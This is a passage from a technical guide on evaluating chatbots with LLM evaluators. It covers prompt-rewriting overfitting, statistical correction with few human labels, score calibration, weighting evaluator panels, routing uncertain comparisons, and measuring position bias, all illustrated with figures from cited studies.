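DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on the held-out items, which Kochelka and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. This seems right, because if those items were harder, the other models should have done worse too, but their scores hardly fell and some rose. Only DeepSeek's errors had guided the rewriting, so the prompt probably contained fixes for its particular mistakes on the 540 items used for the rewriting.

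But the size of the drop is uncertain. DeepSeek's exact matches fell by only 6.7 points, with a standard error of about five points. This version of kappa penalises errors by the square of their size, so a few scores that are wrong by three or four points can lower it a lot. Both kappas also come from the final prompt, so they can't show whether rewriting improved on the original one.

The choice of evaluator would have changed the study's conclusion. DeepSeek scored sentences based on altered facts 0.177 points lower than those based on true facts, while Kimi K3 scored them only 0.049 points lower. Kochelka and colleagues chose Kimi because Claude Opus 5 was too expensive for the full dataset. A team can try its prompt on several other base models in an afternoon, which is worth doing before it spends weeks rewriting the prompt for one.

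### How much can better instructions help?

Rewriting can only help if the evaluator responds to more detailed instructions. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on eight datasets with 34 quality criteria. One prompt only asked for a quality score, another named the criterion (such as "coherence"), and the most detailed also defined it and explained when to give each score. These are the average correlations with human scores:

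| Base model | General quality | Criterion named | Full scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion gave all of the benefit. The full guide helped the two smallest models but made Phi-3 worse. The guide was more useful for judging stories, where the criteria included unusual ones such as surprise, than for judging summaries. A strong model's training already covers common criteria such as coherence reasonably well, but it doesn't cover a company's private standards.

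These models are old, and the guides came from the datasets' annotation instructions, not from an analysis of the evaluators' errors. An optimiser might find more useful wording. Darshan and Divekar tested this with TextGrad, an optimiser that turns written criticism into edits. They tuned on 160 of SummEval's summaries and tested on 480, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the evaluator.

In six of the ten set-ups, twelve rounds of rewriting never beat the original instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". The largest gain, from a correlation of 0.274 to 0.305, came from tuning a separate prompt for each of the four qualities. Performance mostly stayed flat with a validation check, but without one, the correlation in one set-up fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven rounds.

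Good instructions could also interfere with one another. When Darshan and Divekar combined the best instruction for each of the four qualities in a single prompt, correlation fell to 0.220, below the original prompt's 0.284. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction was still four tokens, and the researchers suspect that the longer text drew attention away from the rest.

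Stronger models gained more. With DeepSeek V4 models as both evaluator and rewriter, separate prompts improved from 0.287 to 0.403, and combined prompts from about 0.38 to between 0.41 and 0.43. The method may therefore work with a large model even if it fails with a small one.

Even real gains may not last when the material changes. In some of their runs, Kleinkop and colleagues put low-scoring conversations first, then abruptly changed the mix. The table shows how much rewriting the prompt reduced the error with GPT-5.4 nano. A negative figure means that the error increased.

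| Method | Before the change | Just after | After the next rewrite | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| New rubrics | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| Labelled examples | 10.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GEPA, then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

The new rubrics had the largest gain before the change and the largest loss after it. They may have led the evaluator to expect low scores, which helped only while most scores were low. A team can make the same mistake by tuning on comparisons where the new chatbot nearly always wins.

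### Signs of overfitting

An overfitted prompt often looks thorough, so it's worth reading each revision as well as checking its score. These are common warning signs:

- **A criterion names details from one example.** The lost-card rule is an obvious case. AutoCalibrate's remark about bullet points is harder to judge, because it could reflect a general standard or a few odd summaries.
- **Agreement rises on the errors the rewriting model saw but not on the validation split.** If this continues for two or three rounds, the team should go back to the last prompt that improved both.
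- **The prompt keeps growing.** Exceptions to earlier exceptions usually mean that the model is explaining individual labels, some of which are just noise or reflect a standard that changed during labelling.
- **Old successes turn into errors.** A revision that fixes ten verdicts and breaks nine has gained almost nothing, and the next batch of comparisons could easily reverse the result.
- **The benefit disappears with a small change.** A useful rule should survive rewording, and should usually help more than one strong base model.

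A team can test a doubtful rule by deleting it and rerunning the evaluator on the validation split. If agreement with the human labels stays about the same, the shorter prompt is the better choice.

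## Getting more out of a small number of labels

A team with only 200 labels may not have enough to rewrite a prompt and test the result. It can instead use the labels for statistical correction, which adjusts the evaluator's scores but not its prompt. If the team hasn't bought the labels yet, it can also choose which comparisons people label, to learn more from each label.

### Correcting a win rate

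Suppose an evaluator prefers a new chatbot to the old one in 60% of 1,800 unlabelled comparisons. People label another 200 comparisons, drawn at random from the same source. In these, the evaluator prefers the new chatbot 63% of the time and people prefer it 57% of the time. Subtracting this six-point difference from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 54%. The human labels alone would have given 57%, but the evaluator preferred the new chatbot more often in the 200 comparisons than in the 1,800, which suggests that the 200 happened to favour it.

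This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. With each verdict counted as 1 for the new chatbot and 0 for the old one, the formula is:

**win rate = evaluator's average on the unlabelled comparisons + average of (human − evaluator) on the labelled ones**

In a random sample, the evaluator's average differs between the two groups only by chance, so it cancels out and leaves the human average. The estimate is therefore right on average however biased the evaluator is, although a poor evaluator makes it less precise.

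The variance of the estimate is the evaluator's variance divided by the number of unlabelled comparisons, plus the variance of (human − evaluator) divided by the number of labels. The first term is close to zero when there are many unlabelled comparisons. If people split evenly between the chatbots, one human label has a variance of 0.25. If the evaluator agrees with people 80% of the time and errs equally in both directions, the difference is +1 for 10% of comparisons, −1 for 10% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.20. The 200 labels then give the same precision as 200 × 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 250 labels would without the evaluator.

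At 70% agreement the variance is 0.30, so the team would have done better to ignore the evaluator. A weighted version avoids this by multiplying every evaluator verdict in the formula by a number *λ*. At *λ* = 0 the evaluator has no influence, and at *λ* = 1 the formula is unchanged. With plenty of unlabelled comparisons, the best *λ* is the covariance of the human and evaluator verdicts divided by the evaluator's variance, which gives:

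**variance = human variance × (1 − *ρ*²) ÷ number of labels**

Here *ρ* is the correlation between human and evaluator verdicts. When verdicts are evenly split, *ρ* is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 80% agreement gives 0.6. At that correlation, 200 labels are equivalent to 200 ÷ (1 − 0.6²), or about 310.

| Agreement | Correlation | 200 labels are worth, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
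| 60% | 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 167 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 250 | 313 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 500 | 556 |

With only 1,800 unlabelled comparisons, the 313 falls to 296.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) sets a separate weight on the evaluator's judgments for each pair of models, because an evaluator may judge some pairs better than others. In simulations, the weight approached one for a perfect evaluator and zero for an uninformative one.

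The labelled comparisons must be a random sample of the ones the team wants to score. If the team reuses last month's labels for a new chatbot, the evaluator's bias may have changed. The correction will then be wrong, even if its confidence interval is narrow. A fresh batch of labels can reveal this, but a small one will catch only large changes. With 50 labels and 80% agreement, the average difference between the evaluator and the human labels has a standard error of about six percentage points.

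### Why the saving is smallest for the best models

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) cites a limit on these savings from a paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". The limit applies when the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it judges.

To see why, suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The evaluator answers the same questions, also gets 900 right, and marks the chatbot wrong wherever their answers differ. At best, it catches all 100 of the chatbot's errors. Its own 100 errors then fall on questions the chatbot got right, so half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are correct. The correlation between its marks and the truth is 0.67, so 200 human labels are as useful with the evaluator as 360 would be without it. If both models improved together towards perfect accuracy,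 that 360 would approach 400 but never pass it.

Savings in practice will usually be smaller because language models make many of the same mistakes. If the evaluator in this example also got half of the 100 questions that the chatbot missed wrong, 200 labels would be equivalent to only about 250.

A company testing a model that is better than every available evaluator will still need at least half as many human labels as it would with no evaluator. This limit doesn't apply if the evaluator can check answers more accurately than the model can produce them, for example by running code or using an answer key.

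Noise in preference labels also limits the saving. If single labels match the more popular answer only 75% of the time, even an evaluator that always picks the popular answer has a correlation of only 0.5 with them, so 200 labels used with that evaluator are as informative as at most 267 labels alone.

### A case where correction added little

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, tested correction on chatbots that search for documents before answering. They wanted to know how often the chatbot answered correctly, and how often it followed the right policy, which was to answer correctly if it had found the necessary documents and otherwise say that it didn't know. They started with 200 human-labelled questions and added up to 5,000 labelled by GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average error and the width of the 95% interval in percentage points, for the small open model Apertus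 8B.

| Evaluator labels added | Correct answers: error | Interval | Right policy: error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 8.0 |

Judging by the intervals, 5,000 evaluator labels were worth about 35 extra human labels for correct answers and 75 for the right policy, but the errors hardly changed.

GPT-4o mini accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones. These rates imply a correlation of about 0.42. At that correlation, the weighted formula predicts that the interval for correct answers will shrink by 9%, and it actually shrank by 8%. A team can do this calculation on its first 200 labels before paying for thousands of verdicts.

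The evaluator may have been a little better than it looks. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so "The Beatles" would fail if the reference was "Beatles". Some of the answers that GPT-4o mini accepted but exact matching marked wrong were probably right.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a score from these two rates:

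**true rate = (evaluator's rate − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)**

GPT-4o mini accepted 57% of Apertus's answers overall, so the estimate is (0.57 − 0.43) ÷ (0.88 − 0.43) = 31%, close to the actual 30%. But dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the 57%, and the 88% and 43% rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues' proposed confidence intervals account for uncertainty in all three figures. The method assumes that the two rates stay the same for new models, which a team can check by calculating them separately for each model it has labels for.

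### Calibrating individual scores

Correcting an average doesn't change the score of any single answer, and a team with a pass mark may need individual scores corrected too. *Score calibration* does this by converting each evaluator score into the score that people would probably have given.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use *quantile matching*, which lines up the two sets of scores by rank. Suppose these are the scores in a labelled sample:

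| Score | Share of evaluator's scores | Share of human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |

The lowest 20% of the evaluator's scores are 3s, and the lowest 20% of the human scores are 2s, so a 3 from the evaluator becomes a 2. The lower half of the evaluator's scores ends at 4, and the lower half of the human scores ends at 3, so a 4 becomes a 3. A 5 stays a 5. The converted scores are still too generous at the top, because the method can't separate the evaluator's 5s that should be lower from the rest. The version by Subasic and colleagues updates the conversion as each new label arrives.

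One study compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets, including HelpSteer2 and SummEval, with GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller base models. On held-out items, 14 of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores. Quantile matching ranked first overall and best reproduced the spread of human scores. Calibration also narrowed the gap in error between small and large base models, so a cheaper model may be good enough if a team only needs scores on the right scale.

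Calibration didn't help the evaluators rank answers correctly. The median rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 both before and after. Quantile matching can turn two different scores into a tie but can never reverse their order, so it helps little in choosing the better of two answers.

It can also make a useless evaluator look good, because even random scores would end up with roughly the same spread as people's scores. A team should therefore check errors on individual held-out answers as well as the overall distribution.

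### Combining several evaluators

A team can also use labels to decide how much weight to give each evaluator in a panel. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the best weight for one with accuracy *a* is the natural logarithm of *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). This is 2.2 for an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%. If one 90% evaluator prefers answer A and two 70% evaluators prefer B, A wins by 2.2 to 1.7. An evaluator that is right 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, which reverses its verdicts and makes it as useful as a 70% one.

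This suggests that a team shouldn't discard weak evaluators too quickly. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared full panels with the five most accurate evaluators on four benchmarks. Li used half of each benchmark to fit the weights and calibrate the panel's probabilities, and the other half for testing. The table shows the test loss, which penalizes confident mistakes and is zero for a perfect panel.

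| Benchmark | Evaluators in panel | Full panel | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panels gave better probabilities because disagreement from weak evaluators helps identify difficult comparisons. However, dropping weak evaluators could improve accuracy at picking the winner, so a team that needs only a winner may be better off with a few strong evaluators.

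The losses are surprisingly low. A loss of 0.016 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, on a benchmark where strong single evaluators score around 93%. The labels also record which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer. A team should repeat the comparison on its own labels before paying for dozens of evaluators.

A more flexible approach looks up each combination of verdicts in a table. If evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A and the rest prefer B, the table gives the share of such cases in which people preferred A. Seven evaluators with two possible verdicts each produce 128 combinations, or 2,187 if ties are allowed, so 200 labels would leave most of the table empty.

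Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*) tested when such a table is worthwhile. They used seven evaluators on RewardBench, LLMBar, SummEval and Arena votes, with several different numbers of labels for each. Simple weighting had a lower error than the table in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those. The table did much better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts. Its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

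Zhu and colleagues also count the labels needed to choose the evaluators, fit the weights and compare the finished panels. A team that uses all its labels for fitting has none left to test whether the panel beats its best member. If many held-out comparisons produce combinations of evaluator outputs that never occurred in fitting, the team should use simple weights or fewer evaluators.

Evaluators also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models on whether one sentence follows from another and found that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *AGORA* (2026) acknowledges that a panel weighted using only the evaluators' verdicts can't correct the biases they all share. Human labels are especially useful for correcting these biases.

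With only 20 labels, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score 60% or 80%. *JudgeFolio* (Wang, 2026) therefore starts from the evaluators' records on 197 earlier tasks and relies on those records less as new labels arrive. It treats evaluators like investments and looks for a panel with high average accuracy and steady results. It gives less weight to evaluators that fail together, because they make the results less steady.

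Wang tested 30 evaluators on 35 new tasks. With 100 labels, JudgeFolio's error rate was 11.5% lower in relative terms than with equal weights (for example, 17.7% instead of 20%). The improvement in ranking models was larger. JudgeFolio's rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking, compared with 0.31 for equal weights. At budgets of 5 to 20 labels, a simplified version needed 38% to 43% fewer labels than ordinary accuracy weighting. The full version beat accuracy weighting by a statistically significant margin at only 5 of 19 budgets. If a team's task differs a lot from the earlier ones, the old records could be misleading, and the weights would then change sharply as labels come in.

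Labels can also correct a panel's overall bias. AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback on faulty computer programs. Its *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports a worst-case error of 14.8% for majority voting. A regression fitted to labels from about 200 hours of human work reduced this to 1.2%. However, this was only 1.6 points better than the 2.8% achieved by rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the models flagged it.

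### Ranking models with few human votes

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a panel of LLM evaluators to rank models. They assume that the evaluators' preferences follow a few shared patterns, such as a general view of quality and a liking for long answers, and that some mixture of these patterns also describes human preferences. Human votes are then needed only to determine the mixture. DIAL first estimates each evaluator's position bias, so that this bias isn't counted as a preference.

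Ranking 20 models from human votes alone means estimating 19 differences in quality. With three shared patterns, DIAL has to estimate only three numbers. The price is a permanent error if no mixture of the patterns fits people's tastes. Cai and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, relying on the evaluators is better as long as this error is smaller than:

**(models − 1 − patterns) ÷ (2 × human votes)**

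The error is the extra prediction loss per comparison, on a scale where guessing has a loss of 0.69. For 20 models and three patterns, the error limit is 0.13 with 60 votes and 0.027 with 300. A rough match between the evaluators and people is therefore good enough at first, but it has to be much closer for the evaluators to remain useful once the team has hundreds of votes. DIAL adjusts by giving the human votes more weight when they contradict the evaluators. A team can check DIAL by holding back some human votes and seeing whether it predicts them better than a ranking based only on the other human votes.

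### Choosing what people label

Which items people label can matter more than how many. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model wrote small programs that graded search results for relevance. Giving the model 16 human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labels on the three passages that a standard search method ranked highest had almost no effect.

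Labels from every grade show where people draw the line between "relevant" and "highly relevant". Since a team can't know the human grades in advance, it can choose a few items for people to label from each grade its evaluator gives.

*Metric Match* chooses items for a different purpose, measuring how well an evaluator's scores track human ones. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, describe the procedure:

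1. Run the evaluator and several other language models on all the items.
2. Calculate the evaluator's average correlation with the other models.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that the team can afford to label.
4. Calculate the same average correlation within each subset.
5. Have people label the subset whose figure is closest to the overall one.

If the correlation is 0.70 overall and ranges from 0.58 to 0.81 across subsets, the method picks a subset near 0.70 and so avoids those that are unusually easy or hard for the evaluator.

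Across 15 datasets and four measures of reliability, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, so a team needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same precision. On MedVAL, a medical dataset labelled by experts, this saved up to $1,041.67. Unell and colleagues write that oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, and at that rate the saving equals about two hours of their work.

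The method assumes that a subset representative of how the evaluator compares with other models also represents how it compares with people. This may fail if all the models share a bias, because comparing them can't reveal it. The subset also isn't a simple random sample, so the usual confidence interval doesn't strictly apply. A team can check the result by also labelling a small random sample and comparing the two estimates.

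A team can sometimes save by asking annotators a simpler question. In the document-search study, von Däniken and colleagues calculated how much information different labels give about whether a chatbot followed the right policy. For Qwen3.5 9B, checking only whether it had found the right documents gave 66% of the information in a full label, while checking only the answer gave 29%. If the chatbot answers without finding the documents, it has broken the policy, so annotators don't need to check the answer.

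Another approach is to choose which pairs of models to compare. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a rule that divides a labelling budget among pairs with different costs so that the models' ranking scores are as precise as possible. The rule needs an estimate of how often each model wins, and if that estimate is poor, the labels will go to the wrong pairs.

### Sending hard comparisons to people

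A team can save labels by accepting the evaluator's confident verdicts and having people judge only the rest. This can improve the verdicts, but the labels no longer come from a random sample, so the team can't use them directly to correct a win rate.

Suppose an evaluator is confident about 1,600 comparisons and unsure about 400. It favours the new chatbot more than people do, by 2 points in the first group and 20 in the second. The correct adjustment for the whole set is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points, but a team that labelled only the uncertain comparisons would subtract 20. Labelling a random sample from each group and correcting the groups separately avoids this error.

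Those random labels also show how often the confident verdicts are wrong, which the team needs to know to set the confidence threshold. *SCOPE* lets a user choose an acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, such as 10%. It runs the evaluator on each pair in both orders, combines the results into a measure of uncertainty and flags the verdicts that are too uncertain to accept. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, prove a similar guarantee for agreement with people at a level the user sets.

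Such a guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, and it holds only if new comparisons resemble the labelled ones. An overall error rate of 10% could mean 5% on everyday questions and 30% on code. A team should keep sending people a few confident verdicts from each subject to check, because otherwise it will never see these errors.

### Sending them to a stronger evaluator

A second evaluator can also judge the hard cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a fast reward model scores most answers during chatbot training, and a slower evaluator judges the uncertain pairs.

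*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probability without written reasoning. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows their accuracy. Its last two rows pool results from RewardBench, JudgeBench and a set of factual checks.

| Items | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
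| RewardBench | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| JudgeBench | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer written more elaborately | 76.6% | 90.1% |
| JEV at least 90% confident | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| JEV less than 90% confident | 67.7% | 75.0% |

JEV does well when the verdict is visible in the text, as with a harmful request that a chatbot should refuse. It falls behind when it has to work something out, as in maths, code and logic puzzles. It is usually less confident in those cases, so the researchers accepted its confident verdicts and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. Using a confidence threshold fixed in advance, they sent 31% of 1,610 held-out pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

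The savings were smaller on 570 pairs from two new and harder sources. The researchers used 100 labels from each source to set a cautious threshold, which sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. Accuracy was exactly the same as GPT-6's, and the cost was a quarter lower.

Routing fails when the first evaluator is confidently wrong. On RM-Bench, JEV's error rate among its confident verdicts was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate, but 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. On answers to general questions with no reference text, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 detected false claims 54% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, yet their average confidence was above 90%. A stronger evaluator wouldn't have helped much there, because few of those cases would have reached it.

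The team also has to include the cost of the labels it uses to set the threshold. At the crowd-worker price of $1.14 per label worked out earlier, 100 labels cost $114. Cutting GPT-6's bill by 59% saves about $7.20 per 1,000 comparisons, so the savings cover the cost of the labels after roughly 16,000 comparisons. With specialists at $21.67 per label, that would take about 300,000 comparisons.

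## Tuning an evaluator without human labels

A team without human labels can still check for properties that every good evaluator should have. For example, the verdicts shouldn't depend on the order of the answers or contradict one another. These checks take only computing time, but a poor evaluator can pass them too.

### ZEPO: choosing the most balanced prompt

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, noticed that rewording an evaluator's prompt could greatly change how often it picked the first answer, A. Prompts that led to A and B about equally often also agreed best with people. Their method, ZEPO (Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization), therefore searches for the most balanced prompt:

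1. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes five paraphrases of the current prompt.
2. The evaluator judges the same unlabelled pairs with each paraphrase.
3. A program counts the verdicts for A and B and gives each paraphrase a fairness score.
4. The paraphrase with the best score becomes the current prompt, and the process repeats for five rounds.

With *J* possible verdicts, the score is:

**fairness = −(1 ÷ *J*) × sum of |1 ÷ *J* − share of each verdict|**

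If an evaluator picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, its score is −½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = −0.2. An even split scores 0, and an evaluator that always picks A scores −0.5.

On SummEval, the evaluator judged 2,400 pairs of summaries from ten articles with each paraphrase, so 25 paraphrases took 60,000 verdicts. Those verdicts would cost about $13 at $0.21 per 1,000, the price of the cheapest evaluator that Salinas and colleagues selected.

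One of the original prompts asked which of two summaries was more fluent. It scored −0.417, which means the evaluator picked the summary in the same position about 92% of the time. ZEPO's replacement asked about "smoothness" as well as fluency and scored −0.018.

Zhou and colleagues tested ZEPO on eight measures of summary quality from SummEval and News Room. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores. G-Eval, included for comparison, scores each summary separately.

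| Base model | Original prompt | ZEPO | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no labels. But the original prompts showed each pair in only one order, and averaging the results from both orders is a simpler way to deal with position bias. The researchers tried this on News Room with Llama 3 8B:

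| Prompt | One order | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ZEPO | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Averaging both orders helped more than ZEPO did, and it reduced ZEPO's gain from 0.08 to 0.03. With averaging, ZEPO raised correlation by 0.08 for informativeness and 0.04 for coherence, left it unchanged for relevance and lowered it by 0.01 for fluency.

### What an even split can show

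ZEPO assumes that the better answer is equally likely to be A or B, which is only true if the order is random. Suppose a bank always puts its new chatbot's answer first, and that answer is better 70% of the time. A perfect evaluator would pick A in 70% of comparisons and score −0.2, so ZEPO would rank its prompt below a less accurate one that picks A half the time.

Even with random order, balance says little about accuracy. Let *f* be the share of comparisons that the evaluator gets right when the better answer comes first, and *s* the share when it comes second. Then:

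**share of verdicts for A = (*f* + 1 − *s*) ÷ 2**

**accuracy = (*f* + *s*) ÷ 2**

| Evaluator | *f* | *s* | Picks A | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but biased | 90% | 60% | 65% | −0.15 | 75% |
| Weak but balanced | 55% | 55% | 50% | 0 | 55% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

ZEPO would choose the coin toss over the capable evaluator.

A very uneven split proves that an evaluator is making mistakes. If it picks one position 92% of the time and the better answer is there only half the time, at least 42 of every 100 verdicts are wrong. Almost any paraphrase of the prompt that makes the split more even would be an improvement, which probably explains why ZEPO helped Mistral 7B so much. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 picked one position 58% of the time, which proves only that at least eight of every 100 verdicts are wrong, so ZEPO has much less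 to fix.

An even split can also hide position bias that varies between pairs. Suppose an evaluator picks whichever answer is shown first for 20% of pairs, and whichever is shown second for another 20%. Its verdicts are evenly split between the two positions overall, but they depend on the order for 40% of pairs.

Paraphrasing can also remove useful instructions. The original relevance prompt included instructions to mark down summaries that left out key facts or added unsupported ones. ZEPO's version dropped both instructions and based the choice only on which summary was closer to the article's main points and wording. This prompt's fairness score was almost perfect, at −0.0003. A team that uses ZEPO should read the winning prompt before adopting it.

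### Position bias in newer models

There seems to be no published test of ZEPO on stronger models. Whether it would still help depends on how much position bias they have, and recent measurements of that bias differ widely.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 comparisons and measured how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. For five LLMs from 2026, the difference was at most 6 verdicts per 100. For two older models, it was 21 and 37.

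Other researchers found much larger order effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that, when forced to choose between two summaries, GPT-OSS-120B picked the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 53%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), also on summaries, 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order, mostly in favour of the second summary, compared with 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

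A model's position bias can also vary between tasks. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight evaluators on chatbot answers containing adverts. Only GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference for the first or second answer, although it did show one in the tests by Norman and colleagues. A team should therefore test its own evaluator on a few hundred unlabelled comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders.

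### Averaging both orders

When an evaluator returns probabilities, it is easy to average its results across both answer orders. Suppose it gives the new chatbot's answer an 80% chance of being better when that answer comes first, and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the new chatbot wins. If the team instead required the same winner in both orders, it would record a tie and ignore that the first preference was stronger.

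Graded verdicts also make it possible to measure position bias separately from preference. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If *v*₁ is the verdict in the original order and *v*₂ the verdict after the swap, then:

**preference for the original first answer = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) ÷ 2**

**preference for the first position = (*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ 2**

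Verdicts of +2 and +1 give a preference of 0.5 for the answer and 1.5 for the position, so most of the apparent preference came from the order of the answers.

Averaging over both answer orders takes twice as many evaluator calls and doesn't always improve accuracy by much. When Lukassen and colleagues tried it on JEV and seven similar evaluators, known as typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Averaging also doesn't remove other biases. For example, an evaluator biased toward long answers will usually pick them in either position.

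With more than two answers, the choice of which orders to average over matters. A common approach for four answers is to rotate the list through ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each answer then appears once in every position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four lists. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) recommends orders such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, where every list also appears in reverse. On multiple-choice questions with six options, averaging over orders chosen this way left 5.2% of the order-related variation in Qwen3.8-27B's answers, compared with 13.5% for rotation. Average accuracy over seven models rose by only 0.7 points.

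Evaluators that score a single answer can also have position bias, where they pick a score more often when it appears at a certain place in the scoring guide. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by listing the scores from 1 to 5 in ten different orders. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B picked the last score listed 31% of the time and the first 12%. Averaging scores over different orders improved correlation with human scores mainly for the most biased models, and three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten.

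### Task-specific criteria and repeated scoring

In their April 2026 study of one-sentence criteria, Lail and Markham also had the evaluator score each answer eight times and averaged the scores. This ensemble needs no labels because every score has the same weight. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, with costs relative to scoring each answer once using GPT-5.4 and the standard prompt.

| Base model | One score | One score, criterion | Eight scores | Eight scores, criterion | Cost of last option |
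|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | – | 79.2% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Eight scores cost about five times as much as one, because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt. About 70% of the benefit came from the first three scores. GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores and a criterion was as accurate as GPT-5.4 with eight scores alone, for about a quarter of the price.

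Lail and Markham report a largest gain of 13.5 points, but that figure compares Haiku using eight scores and a criterion to Sonnet using one score and no criterion. Their largest reported gain for GPT-5.4 itself is 11.9 points.

Much of this gain probably comes from breaking ties. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4's scores tied in 20.4% of cases, and the researchers counted every tie as an error. With eight scores, ties fell to 4.5% and accuracy rose by 9.8 points, but outright wrong choices also rose, from 7.9% to 14.0%. Breaking the original ties with a coin toss could have raised accuracy to as much as 81.9% at no extra cost. An evaluator that already has to choose between two answers would probably gain less from repeated scoring.

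An evaluator's score probabilities can provide a similar benefit in a single call. If the evaluator gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the team can record the weighted average, 7.4, instead of 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.4% in one test. Recording only the most likely score produced the most ties.

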